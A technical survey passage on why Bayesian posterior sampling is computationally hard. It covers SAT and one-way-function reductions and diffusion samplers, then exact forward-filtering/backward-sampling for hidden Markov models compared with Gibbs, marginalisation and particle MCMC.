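If the four variables are independent fair coin tosses, each of the 16 settings has prior probability 1/16. When we condition on the formula being true, the likelihood is 1 for settings that satisfy it and 0 for the rest. The posterior is therefore uniform over the satisfying settings, and any sample from it satisfies the formula. There are 11 such settings, all eight with $X$ true and three with $X$ false.

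Four variables are easy to handle by hand, but with 100 variables and a single solution, rejection sampling from the prior would take about $2^{100}$ attempts. SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

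The sampler can be very inaccurate. Suppose the total variation distance between its output and the posterior is 0.9. It still returns a satisfying setting at least 10% of the time, and checking an output against the formula is quick. If a solution exists, the chance that 100 independent runs all miss is at most about 1 in 38,000. A polynomial-time sampler this inaccurate would therefore give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for SAT that never accepts a false solution. Problems with such algorithms form the class RP, and few researchers expect NP to equal RP.

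### Probabilities in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a generative model drawn as a graph, in which each variable's probability table depends only on the variables with arrows into it. The Illinois lecture turns the formula into a network with a node for each variable, a node for each bracket, and further nodes that join the brackets with AND. Each bracket node has a table that simulates OR. The last node in the network is true with probability 11/16.

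*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains how Gregory Cooper used this connection in 1990 to prove that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The probability that the last node is true is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. Multiplying that probability by $2^n$ gives the number of solutions, and counting solutions is thought to be much harder than finding one.

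Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. They considered two kinds of estimate $V$ of a conditional probability $p$. An absolute approximation satisfies $p - \epsilon \le V \le p + \epsilon$, and a relative approximation satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1+\epsilon} \le V \le p(1+\epsilon).$$

Relative approximation is hard because $V$ must be exactly zero when $p$ is zero, however large $\epsilon$ is. A relative approximation for the last node would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution.

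A small absolute error is easier to achieve. For the last node, a few hundred draws from the prior give a decent estimate. But probabilities conditional on the formula being true are still hard to estimate. Suppose an algorithm estimates the probability that $X$ is true, given that the formula is, with an error below 0.5. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has $X$ true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the true probability is below one, so some solution has $X$ false. We can then fix $X$ to that value and repeat with the next variable. After $n$ estimates every variable has a value, and checking whether these values satisfy the formula tells us whether it has a solution.

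Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.5 on every network, a limit also given in the artint.info textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*. An algorithm that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than that. Randomised algorithms face the same limit unless NP = RP. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) adds that a user of simple simulation cannot always work out how many samples to draw, because determining whether the required number is even finite is NP-hard.

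### Cases where approximation is efficient

The reduction from SAT assumes we observe with certainty that the formula is true, which excludes every setting that doesn't satisfy it. Suppose instead that a sensor reports whether the formula is true and is right 99% of the time. A report of "true" makes each satisfying setting 99 times as probable as each of the others. With 100 variables and one solution, the solution's posterior probability is still below $10^{-28}$. Such weak evidence also makes the posterior easy to sample, because rejection sampling keeps on average at least one prior draw in 99.

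Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, proved that a randomised algorithm can approximate inference efficiently in networks without extreme conditional probabilities. Huggins gives the exact condition, which uses a ratio for each value of each variable: the highest probability that any setting of the variable's parents gives that value, divided by the lowest. The largest of these ratios must be at most polynomial in the size of the network. Small probabilities are allowed. For example, a symptom whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003 has a ratio of only 3. The car example fails the condition because the car starts 98% of the time with no fault and never with an empty tank, so the lowest probability is zero. If it started 1% of the time with an empty tank, the ratio would be 98.

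This condition helps less when there are many observations. A hundred independent sensors, each 99% reliable, can together favour one setting over another by a factor of $99^{100}$, which is virtual certainty.

Extreme probabilities can also make inference easier. *Average-Case Analysis of a Search Algorithm for Estimating Prior and Posterior Probabilities* (Poole, 1993) presents a search algorithm for systems that work most of the time. Whenever the user stops it, the algorithm gives an estimate with an error bound. Suppose a machine has 100 parts that each fail independently with probability 0.001. Only 5,051 of the $2^{100}$ cases involve at most two failures, but they account for 99.985% of the prior probability. If an alarm goes off on 1% of days, the neglected cases can make up at most 1.5% of the posterior after an alarm. If it goes off on one day in 10,000, they could make up all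 of it. The approach therefore works better for common faults than for rare ones.

### An easy prior with a hard posterior

The SAT argument proves hardness only for a worst-case formula and a particular observation. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) constructs a prior that is easy to sample but whose posterior is hard to sample for typical observations.

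Their result concerns diffusion models, which generate images and other data by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. At each noise level, a neural network supplies the smoothed score, which is the gradient of the log density of the data with that much noise added. Given accurate scores, a diffusion model samples from its prior in polynomial time. Many applications, such as sharpening a photograph or reconstructing an MRI scan, instead need samples from the posterior after a noisy linear measurement

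$$y = Ax + \text{noise}.$$

The construction starts from a one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given a typical output, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an input that produces it. The hash functions that websites use to store passwords are candidates. In its simplest version, the prior is the distribution of the pair $(s, f(s))$, where $s$ is a string of random bits. If only $f(s)$ is observed, a posterior sample contains an input that produces this output, so a posterior sampler would invert $f$.

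This version leaves a loophole, because a diffusion model might be unable to represent the prior at all. At intermediate noise levels, a noisy point could have come from many different pairs, and averaging over them to compute the score may be intractable. Gupta and colleagues close the loophole by hiding $f(s)$ in fine detail. Each bit of $s$ becomes a coordinate near $+R$ or $-R$, with $R$ large. Each bit of $f(s)$ becomes a coordinate drawn from a Gaussian restricted to a fine grid of spacing $\epsilon$, and the grid is shifted by half a spacing for one of the bit's two values. If $\epsilon = 0.1$, a coordinate of 0.30 stands for one value of the bit and 0.35 for the other.

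Heavy noise blurs the two grids into the same smooth curve, so the coordinates become independent and the scores are easy to compute. With light noise, a network can still recover $s$ from the signs of the first coordinates, then compute $f(s)$ to find the correct grids. The two ranges of noise overlap, so a network of polynomial size can approximate the scores at every noise level.

The measurement covers only the grid coordinates, with noise much smaller than $\epsilon$, so a reading of 0.349 clearly belongs to the shifted grid. To invert $f$ at an output $z$, one encodes $z$ on the grids, adds the noise, runs the posterior sampler and takes the signs of the first coordinates. Therefore, if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can sample this posterior even roughly for 90% of measurements. This limit also covers a network trained in polynomial time to produce posterior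 samples, so it applies to designs such as the Scientist AI proposal. The network that represents the prior need not be deep, because constant-depth circuits can compute many candidate one-way functions.

Rejection sampling is close to optimal here. It keeps each prior draw $x$ with probability $e^{-\|Ax-y\|^2/2\beta^2}$, where $\beta$ is the noise level. Each of the $m$ measurements must match to within about $\beta$, so the number of attempts grows like $(1/\beta)^m$, up to a constant factor in the base. For the hard prior in $d$ dimensions, this is $2^{O(m \log\log d)}$ attempts. If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, every algorithm needs at least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ time. Since $\log\log d$ is below 3 even for a million dimensions, the two exponents differ by little more than constant factors. A much faster algorithm would have to exploit some pattern relating $s$ to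 $f(s)$, and a one-way function has none that a fast algorithm can use.

All these limits rest on unproved assumptions. P versus NP was still unsolved in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), although *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumors of unpublished results. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. The theorem assumes only that some one-way function exists, so breaking particular ciphers does not refute that assumption. A proof that P = NP would, because it would rule out one-way functions.

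### Hardness from coin tosses and noisy comparisons

A hard posterior doesn't require a prior with a cryptographic secret in it. Bruna and Han (2024), in *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport*, start from independent fair coin tosses, $x_i = \pm 1$. After a linear measurement with noise level $\sigma$, the posterior is

$$p(x \mid y) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac12 x^T Q x + b^T x\right), \qquad Q = \frac{A^T A}{\sigma^2},$$

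where $b$ depends on the observation. This is an Ising model, like the grid of plus and minus sites that slows Gibbs sampling, but any two variables can now interact. Known results link the difficulty to the spread of $Q$, the gap between its largest and smallest eigenvalues.

| Spread of $Q$ | What is known for general $Q$ |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Gibbs sampling is efficient |
| Above 1 | Hard for low-degree polynomial methods, a weaker kind of evidence |
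| Above 2 | No efficient sampler works for all such models unless NP = RP |

Bruna and Han show that the hardness persists when narrow Gaussian peaks replace the points at $\pm 1$, so it does not come from the variables being discrete.

Each interaction in an Ising model is equivalent to a noisy report on whether two variables agree. If every variable takes part in 20 such comparisons, each right 53% of the time, the spread can reach 2.4, which is in the NP-hard range. The probabilities here, 0.47 and 0.53, are both close to 0.5, so avoiding extreme probabilities is not enough to extend Dagum and Luby's guarantee to arbitrarily many observations unless NP = RP.

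When $Q$ is a typical symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise, specialised algorithms can sample the model up to a spread of 4, even though sampling is NP-hard in the worst case for spreads between 2 and 4. Beyond 4, every algorithm whose output changes smoothly with $Q$ fails on these matrices.

The type of measurement also matters. If $A$ is the identity, so that the observation is $x$ plus noise, a diffusion model can sample the posterior exactly. Once rescaled, the observation has the same distribution as a point partway through the model's noising process, so denoising can start from there. Bruna and Han's tilted transport extends this idea by converting the posterior into a new one that may have only one peak, because its prior is noisier and its measurement more informative. A Langevin chain samples the new posterior, and the diffusion model's denoising steps turn the result into a sample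 from the original. For the coin-toss prior, the method provably works up to a spread of 1. Gupta's measurement is at the opposite extreme from the identity, because it captures some coordinates almost perfectly and the others not at all.

### Choosing an action without the posterior

A machine that has to act may only need to choose a good action, without sampling from the posterior. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) studies this task, which looks easier than sampling. The possible states, actions and payoffs are few and fixed. The decision maker receives a signal and a full description of the random process that generates signals from the hidden state, and must choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

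Liu proves that no polynomial-time rule can always choose the best action under the posterior, unless one action is best in every state. The result assumes P ≠ PP, where PP is a class of problems that includes deciding whether more than half of all settings of a formula's variables satisfy it. In the proof, the posterior lies on a line between two beliefs, at a position equal to the fraction of settings that satisfy a formula. The best action changes at the midpoint, so choosing it reveals whether that fraction is above one half. Taken alone, this is a weak objection to Bayesian decision-making, because the two actions are almost equally good near the midpoint.

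Even approximately optimal decisions can be intractable. For example, a doctor might have two treatments for two possible illnesses. The right treatment is worth 1, the wrong one 0.2, and 70% of patients have the first illness. A doctor who ignores all tests and always gives the same treatment gets at least 20% of the best achievable payoff after any test result. If P ≠ NP, no efficient deterministic rule can guarantee 21% after every result of every possible test, even if each test has only two results. Averaged over results, always treating the first illness gets 76% of the optimum. Liu shows that guaranteeing a larger average share is also intractable, under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP on which several cryptosystems rely.

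There is an exception when the number of possible test results is modest and occasional failure is acceptable. The doctor can simulate the test many times for each illness and use the frequency of each result to estimate its probability. The number of simulations needed grows in proportion to the number of possible results, so this is practical for a blood test with ten results but not for a scan with a million pixels, where the simulation may never produce the same image twice.

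### What a fast sampler can guarantee

*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) avoids these limits by pursuing a weaker goal than sampling from the posterior. Its algorithm first replaces the prior with a Gaussian, so that a Langevin chain can quickly find points that fit the measurement. It then introduces a heavily noised version of the prior, reduces the noise slowly enough for the chain to track the changing distribution, and stops shortly before the noise is gone. The proof assumes a smooth prior with light tails and a log-likelihood with a single peak.

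In polynomial time, the output meets two guarantees. It is close in total variation distance to a posterior, but one based on a slightly noised prior. It is also close to the true posterior $\pi$ in Fisher divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left\| \nabla \log \frac{\rho}{\pi} \right\|^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the output distribution. Fisher divergence compares the slopes of the log densities, so it captures the shape of each mode but hardly registers how much probability the mode holds. Take two distant peaks with weights of 50% each, and compare them with the same peaks at 99% and 1%. Near either peak the two densities differ only by a constant factor, which has no effect on the slope. The Fisher divergence is close to zero, although the two distributions disagree about which hypothesis to believe.

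The first guarantee is meant to ensure correct weights, and it does so when a little noise in the prior does not change them. It fails on Gupta's construction because, as Parulekar and colleagues point out, enough noise blurs the grids and makes the posterior uniform over all values of $s$. A sampler can then satisfy both guarantees without providing any information about $s$.

The polynomial guarantee is also weak. The proven bound on the Fisher divergence is of order $d^{3/2}\kappa^{-3/32}$, where $\kappa$ is the factor by which the algorithm slows its removal of noise. Halving the bound requires a $\kappa$ about 1,600 times larger, and keeping it constant as the dimension grows requires $\kappa$ to grow like $d^{16}$. The algorithm may do much better in practice than the bound guarantees.

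### Do real problems contain the hard cases?

CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* concludes from the hardness results that general samplers must fail on some problems, which is correct if P ≠ NP. This seriously limits any system meant to automate inference for whatever model a user writes, since a few lines of code can express a hash function. The paper also concludes that "the only way out is to simplify the problem", for instance by assuming that more of the variables are independent. That doesn't follow, because a sampler that fails on contrived models can still succeed on the model that matters without any simplification.

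The usual reply is that natural problems avoid the hard cases. Random Ising models support this, as do SAT solvers, which routinely handle industrial formulas with very large numbers of variables. Gupta and colleagues also note that the approximate diffusion samplers people use every day "seem to do a decent job", but this evidence is weaker than it looks. A convincing reconstruction of a photograph shows that the sampler found one plausible answer, but it is little evidence that the sampler gave the alternatives their correct weights.

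Hard cases aren't always exotic either, since slightly informative comparisons between coin tosses are enough to produce them. An encrypted message also defines a posterior over its contents that nobody can sample without the key, though a machine can be highly intelligent without breaking encryption. Other agents are a bigger concern. Liu suggests that a sender might design signals to be hard for the receiver to interpret. If so, a machine that deals with competitors or fraudsters would face hard cases more often than one that studies the weather. The reply that natural posteriors are easy to sample would be much stronger if someone could identify the property that makes them easy and check for it. Low spread, few possible signals and moderate probabilities are examples, but nobody has shown that a model of a room full of people has any of these properties.

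A second reply is that every general learning method has similar worst cases. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to train even a three-unit neural network to fit its data perfectly, yet neural networks have succeeded anyway. Inverting a one-way function $f$ is also hard for every method, so a network trained to predict $s$ directly from $f(s)$ will fail just as a sampler does. NP-hardness is therefore a poor reason to prefer one approach to the other.

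The two approaches still differ, because a generative model can introduce hard problems that the task doesn't require solving. Suppose a machine observes $f(s)$ with a little noise each day and has to predict tomorrow's reading. Averaging the past readings is enough. A sampler that first draws $s$ from its posterior would have to invert the one-way function $f$. A Bayesian could avoid this by marginalising out $s$ and predicting the reading directly, but a general-purpose sampler run on the full model would not find that shortcut by itself.

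A trained predictor only has to do well on the kind of data it will encounter, and its users can measure that on held-out examples. A Bayesian system's predictions can be tested the same way, but held-out examples cannot confirm its main additional attraction, which is that it weighs every hypothesis correctly, including those that matter only in situations nobody has seen yet.

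## Hidden Markov models: an exact algorithm compared with general-purpose sampling

Some models have a recognisable structure that makes their posteriors easy to sample. The best-known example is the hidden Markov model (HMM), in which an unseen state changes step by step and each step gives a noisy observation. The next state and the current observation each depend only on the current state. Fearnhead and Sherlock (2025), in *MCMC for State Space Models*, list uses in DNA analysis, speech, epidemics and the study of ion channels in cells. An exact algorithm can sample the hidden states of an HMM, so one can measure how much a general-purpose sampler loses by ignoring the structure.

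### Filtering forwards and sampling backwards

Suppose a machine is either in order or out of adjustment, and nobody can see which. Each hour it switches condition with probability 0.1. An inspector checks one part the machine makes each hour. The part is defective 10% of the time if the machine is in order and 50% of the time if it is out of adjustment. At the start, both conditions are equally likely.

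Write $X_t$ for the state at time $t$, $P_{lk}$ for the probability of moving from state $l$ to state $k$, and $f_k(y)$ for the probability of observing $y$ in state $k$. With $n$ observations, the posterior probability of a whole path of states is

$$p(x_{1:n} \mid y_{1:n}) \propto p(x_1)\, f_{x_1}(y_1) \prod_{t=2}^{n} P_{x_{t-1}x_t}\, f_{x_t}(y_t).$$

With $K$ states, the normalising constant is a sum over $K^n$ paths. For two states and 1,000 hours, that is $2^{1000}$ terms, about $10^{301}$. But all the paths that are in state $l$ at a given time can continue in the same ways, whatever happened earlier, so the algorithm can add up their probabilities and extend only the total.

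This leads to a recursion called forward filtering. It starts with the probability of each state given the observations so far, uses the transition probabilities to predict the next state, and corrects the prediction with the new observation:

$$\Pr(X_t = k \mid y_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{c_t}\, f_k(y_t) \sum_{l=1}^{K} \Pr(X_{t-1} = l \mid y_{1:t-1})\, P_{lk}.$$

The constant $c_t$ makes the $K$ probabilities add up to one. It is also the probability of the new observation given the earlier ones, so the product $c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n$ is the probability of all the data. Computing this normalising constant would otherwise require a sum over every path.

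Suppose the inspector sees a good part, two defective ones and another good one.

| Hour | Part | Out of adjustment, predicted | $c_t$ | Out of adjustment, after seeing the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.357 |
| 2 | Defective | 0.386 | 0.254 | 0.758 |
| 3 | Defective | 0.707 | 0.383 | 0.923 |
| 4 | Good | 0.839 | 0.565 | 0.743 |

In hour 2, the predicted probability that the machine is out of adjustment is $0.643 \times 0.1 + 0.357 \times 0.9 = 0.386$. Multiplying by the 50% chance of a defect gives 0.193. The same calculation for a machine in order gives $0.614 \times 0.1 = 0.061$. The total is 0.254, so the updated probability that the machine is out of adjustment is $0.193/0.254 = 0.758$. Multiplying the totals for all four hours gives 0.0385, the same result as adding up all 16 paths.

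Each row uses only the observations up to that hour, so drawing the states from the last column separately would be wrong. The correct method works backwards. It draws the last state from the last row, then draws each earlier state given the one that follows it. Once the state at time $t+1$ is known, later observations provide no further information about the state at time $t$, so

$$\Pr(X_t = l \mid X_{t+1} = k,\, y_{1:n}) \propto \Pr(X_t = l \mid y_{1:t})\, P_{lk}.$$

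Suppose the draw for hour 4 is "out of adjustment", which has probability 0.743. For hour 3, the weights are then $0.923 \times 0.9 = 0.831$ for "out of adjustment" and $0.077 \times 0.1 = 0.008$ for "in order", so the probability of drawing "out of adjustment" again is 0.991. If the draws for hours 3 and 2 are also "out of adjustment", the probabilities for hours 2 and 1 are 0.966 and 0.833. The product of all four probabilities is 0.592, which is exactly the posterior probability that the machine was out of adjustment throughout. The algorithm samples every path with its correct probability and draws each path independently of the previous one, so there is no convergence to check.

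The forward pass takes about $nK^2$ multiplications and the backward pass about $nK$. For two states and 1,000 hours, that is 4,000 and 2,000.

### Changing one state at a time

A general-purpose Gibbs sampler treats the 1,000 states as separate unknowns and resamples each given the others. If the states before and after time $t$ are $i$ and $j$, it draws state $k$ with probability proportional to $P_{ik} P_{kj} f_k(y_t)$. One sweep through all the states takes about $nK$ multiplications, which is somewhat less computation than an exact draw.

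Now suppose that the machine keeps its condition with probability 0.99 and the observations are uninformative. If both neighbouring states are "in order", the state between them changes to "out of adjustment" with probability

$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.99^2 + 0.01^2} = \frac{1}{9{,}802}.$$

On average, the sampler would visit a state in the middle of a run about 9,800 times before changing it. If the observation there were nine times more probable in the other state, the chance of a change on each visit would still be only 1 in 1,090.

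Most movement therefore happens at the boundaries between runs, where the two neighbours differ and both choices are equally likely, so each boundary drifts like a random walk. If each sweep visits the hours in order, a boundary's displacement per sweep has mean zero and variance 2. An average run lasts 100 hours, and a boundary needs about $100^2/2 = 5{,}000$ sweeps to drift that far. Forward filtering and backward sampling draws an entirely new path with about as much computation as three sweeps. If the machine kept its condition with probability 0.999, the runs would be ten times longer, and a boundary would need about 500,000 sweeps to drift the length of an average run.

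This is slow, but much milder than the exponential bottleneck in the Ising model, because a boundary in a chain is a single point and does not have to stretch across a grid. The number of sweeps needed therefore depends mainly on the length of the runs and hardly on the number of hours. The sampler fails completely only when switching is impossible, because then there are just two paths and changing one state at a time never leads from one to the other.

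Fearnhead and Sherlock measured this on simulated DNA with two kinds of region, one richer in the bases A and C and the other in G and T. They counted the positions the sampler assigned to the wrong kind of region and measured how strongly that count was correlated from one sweep to the next. Mixing was poor when the regions were long, and less informative bases also slowed it, but to a lesser extent.

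They found the same pattern in a stochastic volatility model, in which the size of daily price movements depends on a hidden volatility that changes gradually. A Metropolis–Hastings sampler that updated one day at a time accepted more than 99% of its proposals, yet it mixed poorly when volatility was strongly correlated from day to day. Each proposal fitted the neighbouring days so closely that it was rarely rejected but hardly changed the path. Proposing whole blocks of days at once worked much better. With a day-to-day correlation of 0.99, the acceptance rate stayed above 1% even for blocks of 2,500 days.

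Single-site sampling is sometimes a better choice than the exact algorithm. With 1,000 possible states, a forward pass takes about 1,000 times as much computation as a single-site sweep, and a few sweeps are enough if successive states depend only weakly on each other.

### Unknown parameters

The switching probabilities and defect rates are usually unknown too. The standard approach alternates between drawing a path given the parameters and drawing the parameters given the path. This can be slow even when each path is an exact draw. A path of 1,000 hours with 100 switches implies a switching probability of $0.10 \pm 0.01$, even if the observations alone are consistent with anything from 0.05 to 0.20. The next parameters therefore stay close to the previous ones, and the next path resembles the previous path.

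Rydén (2008), in *EM versus Markov chain Monte Carlo for Estimation of Hidden Markov Models*, ran this sampler on 1,000 simulated observations from a three-state model with means of −2, 0 and 2. His figures imply that 10,000 sweeps were equivalent to about 7,800 independent draws of the middle mean when the noise standard deviation was 0.5, but only about 750 when it was 1. More data would not help, because the path would still carry the same share of the information about the parameters.

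A change of variables sometimes helps. In the volatility model, one can describe each day's volatility either relative to its long-run level or in absolute terms. Fearnhead and Sherlock tried both with a day-to-day correlation of 0.99. Successive draws of the long-run level had a correlation of 0.98 in the relative version and 0.29 in the absolute one. If these correlations decay geometrically, 1,000 draws are as informative as about 10 independent draws in the relative version and 550 in the absolute one. With a day-to-day correlation of 0.8, the relative version did better, with a correlation between successive draws of 0.11, compared with 0.89 in the absolute version.

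Rydén also compared MCMC with expectation–maximisation (EM), which uses the same recursions to find a single best setting of the parameters. EM was the quickest way to get a point estimate, but it does not measure uncertainty. To get a 90% interval for one mean, he generated 661 artificial datasets and ran EM on each, which took 2,177 seconds. The Gibbs sampler took about 237 seconds to reach the same precision. He notes that a normal approximation around the EM estimate would be quicker than either, if one trusts the approximation.

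The difference was also large when the number of states was unknown. Rydén analysed 1,700 daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index from the 1950s. An MCMC sampler that could add and remove states ran for 19 hours. EM with simulated datasets took about 100 hours to test two states against three, and 262 hours to test three against four. Much of that time was spent restarting EM from 50 random points for every dataset, because EM can stop at a local maximum, just as a sampler can get stuck around one.

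The MCMC run also had weaknesses. It accepted only 2.3% of its proposals to change the number of states, and it gave a two-state model a probability of 43%, although the test firmly rejected two states. Rydén warns that such results can depend heavily on the prior.

### How much marginalising the states saves

One can marginalise the hidden path instead of sampling it. The forward recursion computes the probability of the data for any setting of the parameters, so a Markov chain can sample only the parameters. This removes hundreds or thousands of unknowns, but each step of the chain has to run the recursion.

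Ecologists have tested this trade-off on capture–recapture data, which they collect by marking animals and recording which ones they see again in later years. An animal that nobody sees may be dead or have been missed, so its true state is hidden and each animal has its own short HMM. *Efficient Markov Chain Monte Carlo Sampling for Hierarchical Hidden Markov Models* (Turek, de Valpine and Paciorek, 2016) compared samplers on three such datasets using NIMBLE, a software package for building MCMC samplers. The table shows gains in efficiency, measured as effective sample size per second, for the parameter that mixed most slowly.

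| Dataset | Hidden states | Parameters | Time for 100,000 samples, before and after marginalising | Gain from marginalising | Gain after also updating correlated parameters together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dippers (river birds) | 848 | 2 | 4 minutes, 5 seconds | 60-fold | Not tested |
| Orchids | 2,157 | 19 | 42 minutes, 36 minutes | None | 3-fold |
| Geese | 14,437 | 21 | 24 hours, 20 minutes | 70-fold | Nearly 1,000-fold |

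The gains had different causes. For the dippers, the 60-fold gain came mostly from the program running about 48 times faster, and only in small part from better mixing. Because death is permanent, the probability of each bird's record reduces to a simple formula, so the program didn't need the full recursion. The same formula gave a 15-fold gain in JAGS, another widely used package.

The 11,200 geese had only 153 distinct records. Computing the probability of each distinct record once, instead of once per goose, cuts the computation by a factor of 73, which accounts for the whole 70-fold gain. This works only after marginalising out the hidden states, because otherwise every goose needs its own.

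The orchid data needed the full recursion and had few repeated records to pool. Marginalising saved little time and made mixing slightly worse. The main obstacle was the correlation between parameters, which reached 0.98 for some pairs. Updating those pairs together gave the 3-fold gain.

The records in these datasets cover only 4 to 11 years. The experiments therefore do not test the slow drift of boundaries in long sequences, but they show that marginalising can save a lot of computation even when the hidden states are not badly stuck.

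Yackulic, Dodrill and Dzul (2020) promote marginalisation for models of animal populations in *A need for speed in Bayesian population models*. Zhang, Pullin and colleagues (2022) report in *Investigating the efficiency of marginalising over discrete parameters in Bayesian computations* that the fastest program in that comparison was more than 1,000 times as efficient as the slowest one that sampled the hidden states. They also point out that the fastest program was written in Stan. The comparison therefore combines the effect of marginalising with that of Stan's Hamiltonian sampler.

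Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these effects by running marginalised and full versions of the same model in JAGS, restricted to the same samplers. They used mixtures of two or three Gaussians, and a model that infers each item's true category from several people's fallible ratings. Marginalising alone did not reliably improve efficiency. Stan usually did best, but it uses a different sampler as well as requiring marginalisation, so we cannot attribute its advantage to marginalising alone.

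This result is consistent with the case for exact sampling in HMMs. In both models, the hidden categories are independent of each other once the parameters are fixed, so updating them one at a time is already an exact joint draw. The hidden states in an HMM still depend on their neighbours, which makes one-at-a-time updates slow.

Model fitting can be made more efficient even after marginalising. Muller and Badia-Boher, in *A new computational framework for speeding up the fitting of multistate capture–mark–recapture*, noticed that standard programs spend much of their time multiplying by zero because they include impossible transitions, such as a bird going from two years old to one. Leaving these out gave the same estimates up to 13 times more efficiently in NIMBLE and 18 times in JAGS. On real data from German white storks, the gains were 11-fold and 5-fold respectively.

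### Exact steps inside a general-purpose sampler

In each of these speed-ups, an exact calculation handles the hidden states, while MCMC still explores the parameters. Stan needs this division because its Hamiltonian sampler cannot handle discrete states. Stan's *Latent Discrete Parameters* advises users to marginalise discrete unknowns. Stan also has built-in functions for HMMs, including one that computes the probability of the data by summing over all paths and one that draws a path. Hollanders's *Efficient Bayesian implementations of capture-recapture models with Stan* applies the approach to 16 types of model. Its programs first estimate survival and detection rates, then draw the hidden states to recover quantities such as population size.

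Chowdhary, Milinanni and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Exact Conditionals Improves Conditioning*, analyse the general form of this method. A Markov chain samples one group of unknowns $\theta$ from its marginal distribution, and an exact draw then supplies the remaining unknowns $x$. If the chain's distribution after $t$ steps is $\mu_t(\theta)$, its total variation distance from the full posterior $\pi$ is

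$$\frac12 \iint \pi(x \mid \theta)\,\bigl|\mu_t(\theta) - \pi(\theta)\bigr|\, dx\, d\theta = \frac12 \int \bigl|\mu_t(\theta) - \pi(\theta)\bigr|\, d\theta.$$

Because the exact draw adds no error, the combined sampler converges as fast as the chain on $\theta$ alone, however many unknowns $x$ contains. Chowdhary and colleagues prove better upper bounds on its mixing time than those for sampling $\theta$ and $x$ jointly. Their bounds are for continuous unknowns, but the identity also holds for an HMM if a sum over paths replaces the integral over $x$.

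The chain on $\theta$ can still be slow, since its target distribution may have several peaks and it needs well-chosen proposals. Fearnhead and Sherlock cite a study of models for randomly timed events in which a Gibbs sampler that alternated between sampling the path and sampling the parameters outperformed a random walk on the parameters with the path marginalised out.

### Where the recursion stops working

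Forward filtering needs a table with one entry for each possible state, and the table can become too large. Suppose an epidemic model follows 20 people, each either infected or not, who can infect each other. The joint state has $2^{20}$ values, about a million, so a general transition step takes about $10^{12}$ multiplications. With 100 people, the table would need $2^{100}$ entries, about $10^{30}$, which is far too many to store. A common compromise is to draw one person's whole history at a time, given everyone else's, which needs only a two-state recursion. This handles dependence over time exactly, but dependence between people is still handled by Gibbs sampling, which is slow if each person's history largely determines the others'.

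Continuous states cause a similar problem. *MCMC for non-linear state space models* (2013) notes that, among models with this chain structure, only HMMs and linear models with Gaussian noise have efficient exact algorithms. In the Gaussian case, a mean and a covariance matrix completely describe the distribution of the state, and the Kalman filter updates them at each step. For other models, one could divide the state space into a grid, but 100 grid points per dimension gives a million states in three dimensions.

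The recursion also requires each observation to depend on a separate part of the hidden path. This condition fails in a method Rydén describes for counting copies of DNA along a chromosome, because each measurement averages over a stretch of DNA and neighbouring stretches can overlap by up to 30% of their length. One part of the hidden path can then affect several measurements, which rules out an efficient forward–backward algorithm. Even EM needed MCMC to sample the path, and its estimates of some switching rates kept rising as it added brief changes of state to fit the noise. Rydén recommends a Bayesian analysis here because a prior keeps those rates reasonable.

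### Small pools and particles

When the full table is too large, the same recursion can run on a small selection of states. The embedded HMM method creates a pool of candidate states for each time, always including the chain's current state at that time, and uses forward filtering and backward sampling to choose a path through the pools. With 10 candidates at each of 1,000 times, it can choose among $10^{1000}$ paths with about 100,000 multiplications. The pools are random and change at every iteration, so the chain can eventually reach any path. Shestopaloff and Neal (2016) extended the method to states with many dimensions. The extended version performed about as well as a well-tuned sampler that combined a particle method with other updates.

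Particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, build up their selection of states as they move through the data. A particle filter begins with, say, 100 guesses at the first state. It weights each guess by how probable the first observation would be if that guess were correct, draws a new set of 100 in proportion to the weights, and simulates each one a step forward. It repeats this for each later observation.

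Redrawing the particles at each step is essential. Suppose each observation adds an independent, roughly Gaussian amount with variance 0.1 to the log weight of a simulated path. Without redrawing, the effective sample size after 400 observations is $e^{-40}$ times the number of particles, so one particle would carry almost all the weight. Redrawing makes the weights equal before each new observation, which keeps the effective sample size at $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of the number of particles.

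The average weight at each step estimates $c_t$, and the product of these averages is an unbiased estimate of the probability of the data. A Metropolis–Hastings chain on the parameters can use this estimate in place of the true probability and still have exactly the right long-run distribution, as long as it keeps the estimate for its current state and does not recompute it. This works because the random numbers in the filter act as additional unknowns, and averaging over them recovers the true probability.

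Noise in the estimate slows the chain down. If the estimated probability of the data is too high at some setting, the chain may reject every move away from that setting for a long time. Fearnhead and Sherlock ran the method on 400 observations from the volatility model. With 50 particles, the variance of the log estimate was 4.4 and the chain was visibly stuck for long periods. With 200 particles, the variance was 0.8, close to the recommended value of 1. The number of particles has to grow in proportion to the number of observations, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of observations.

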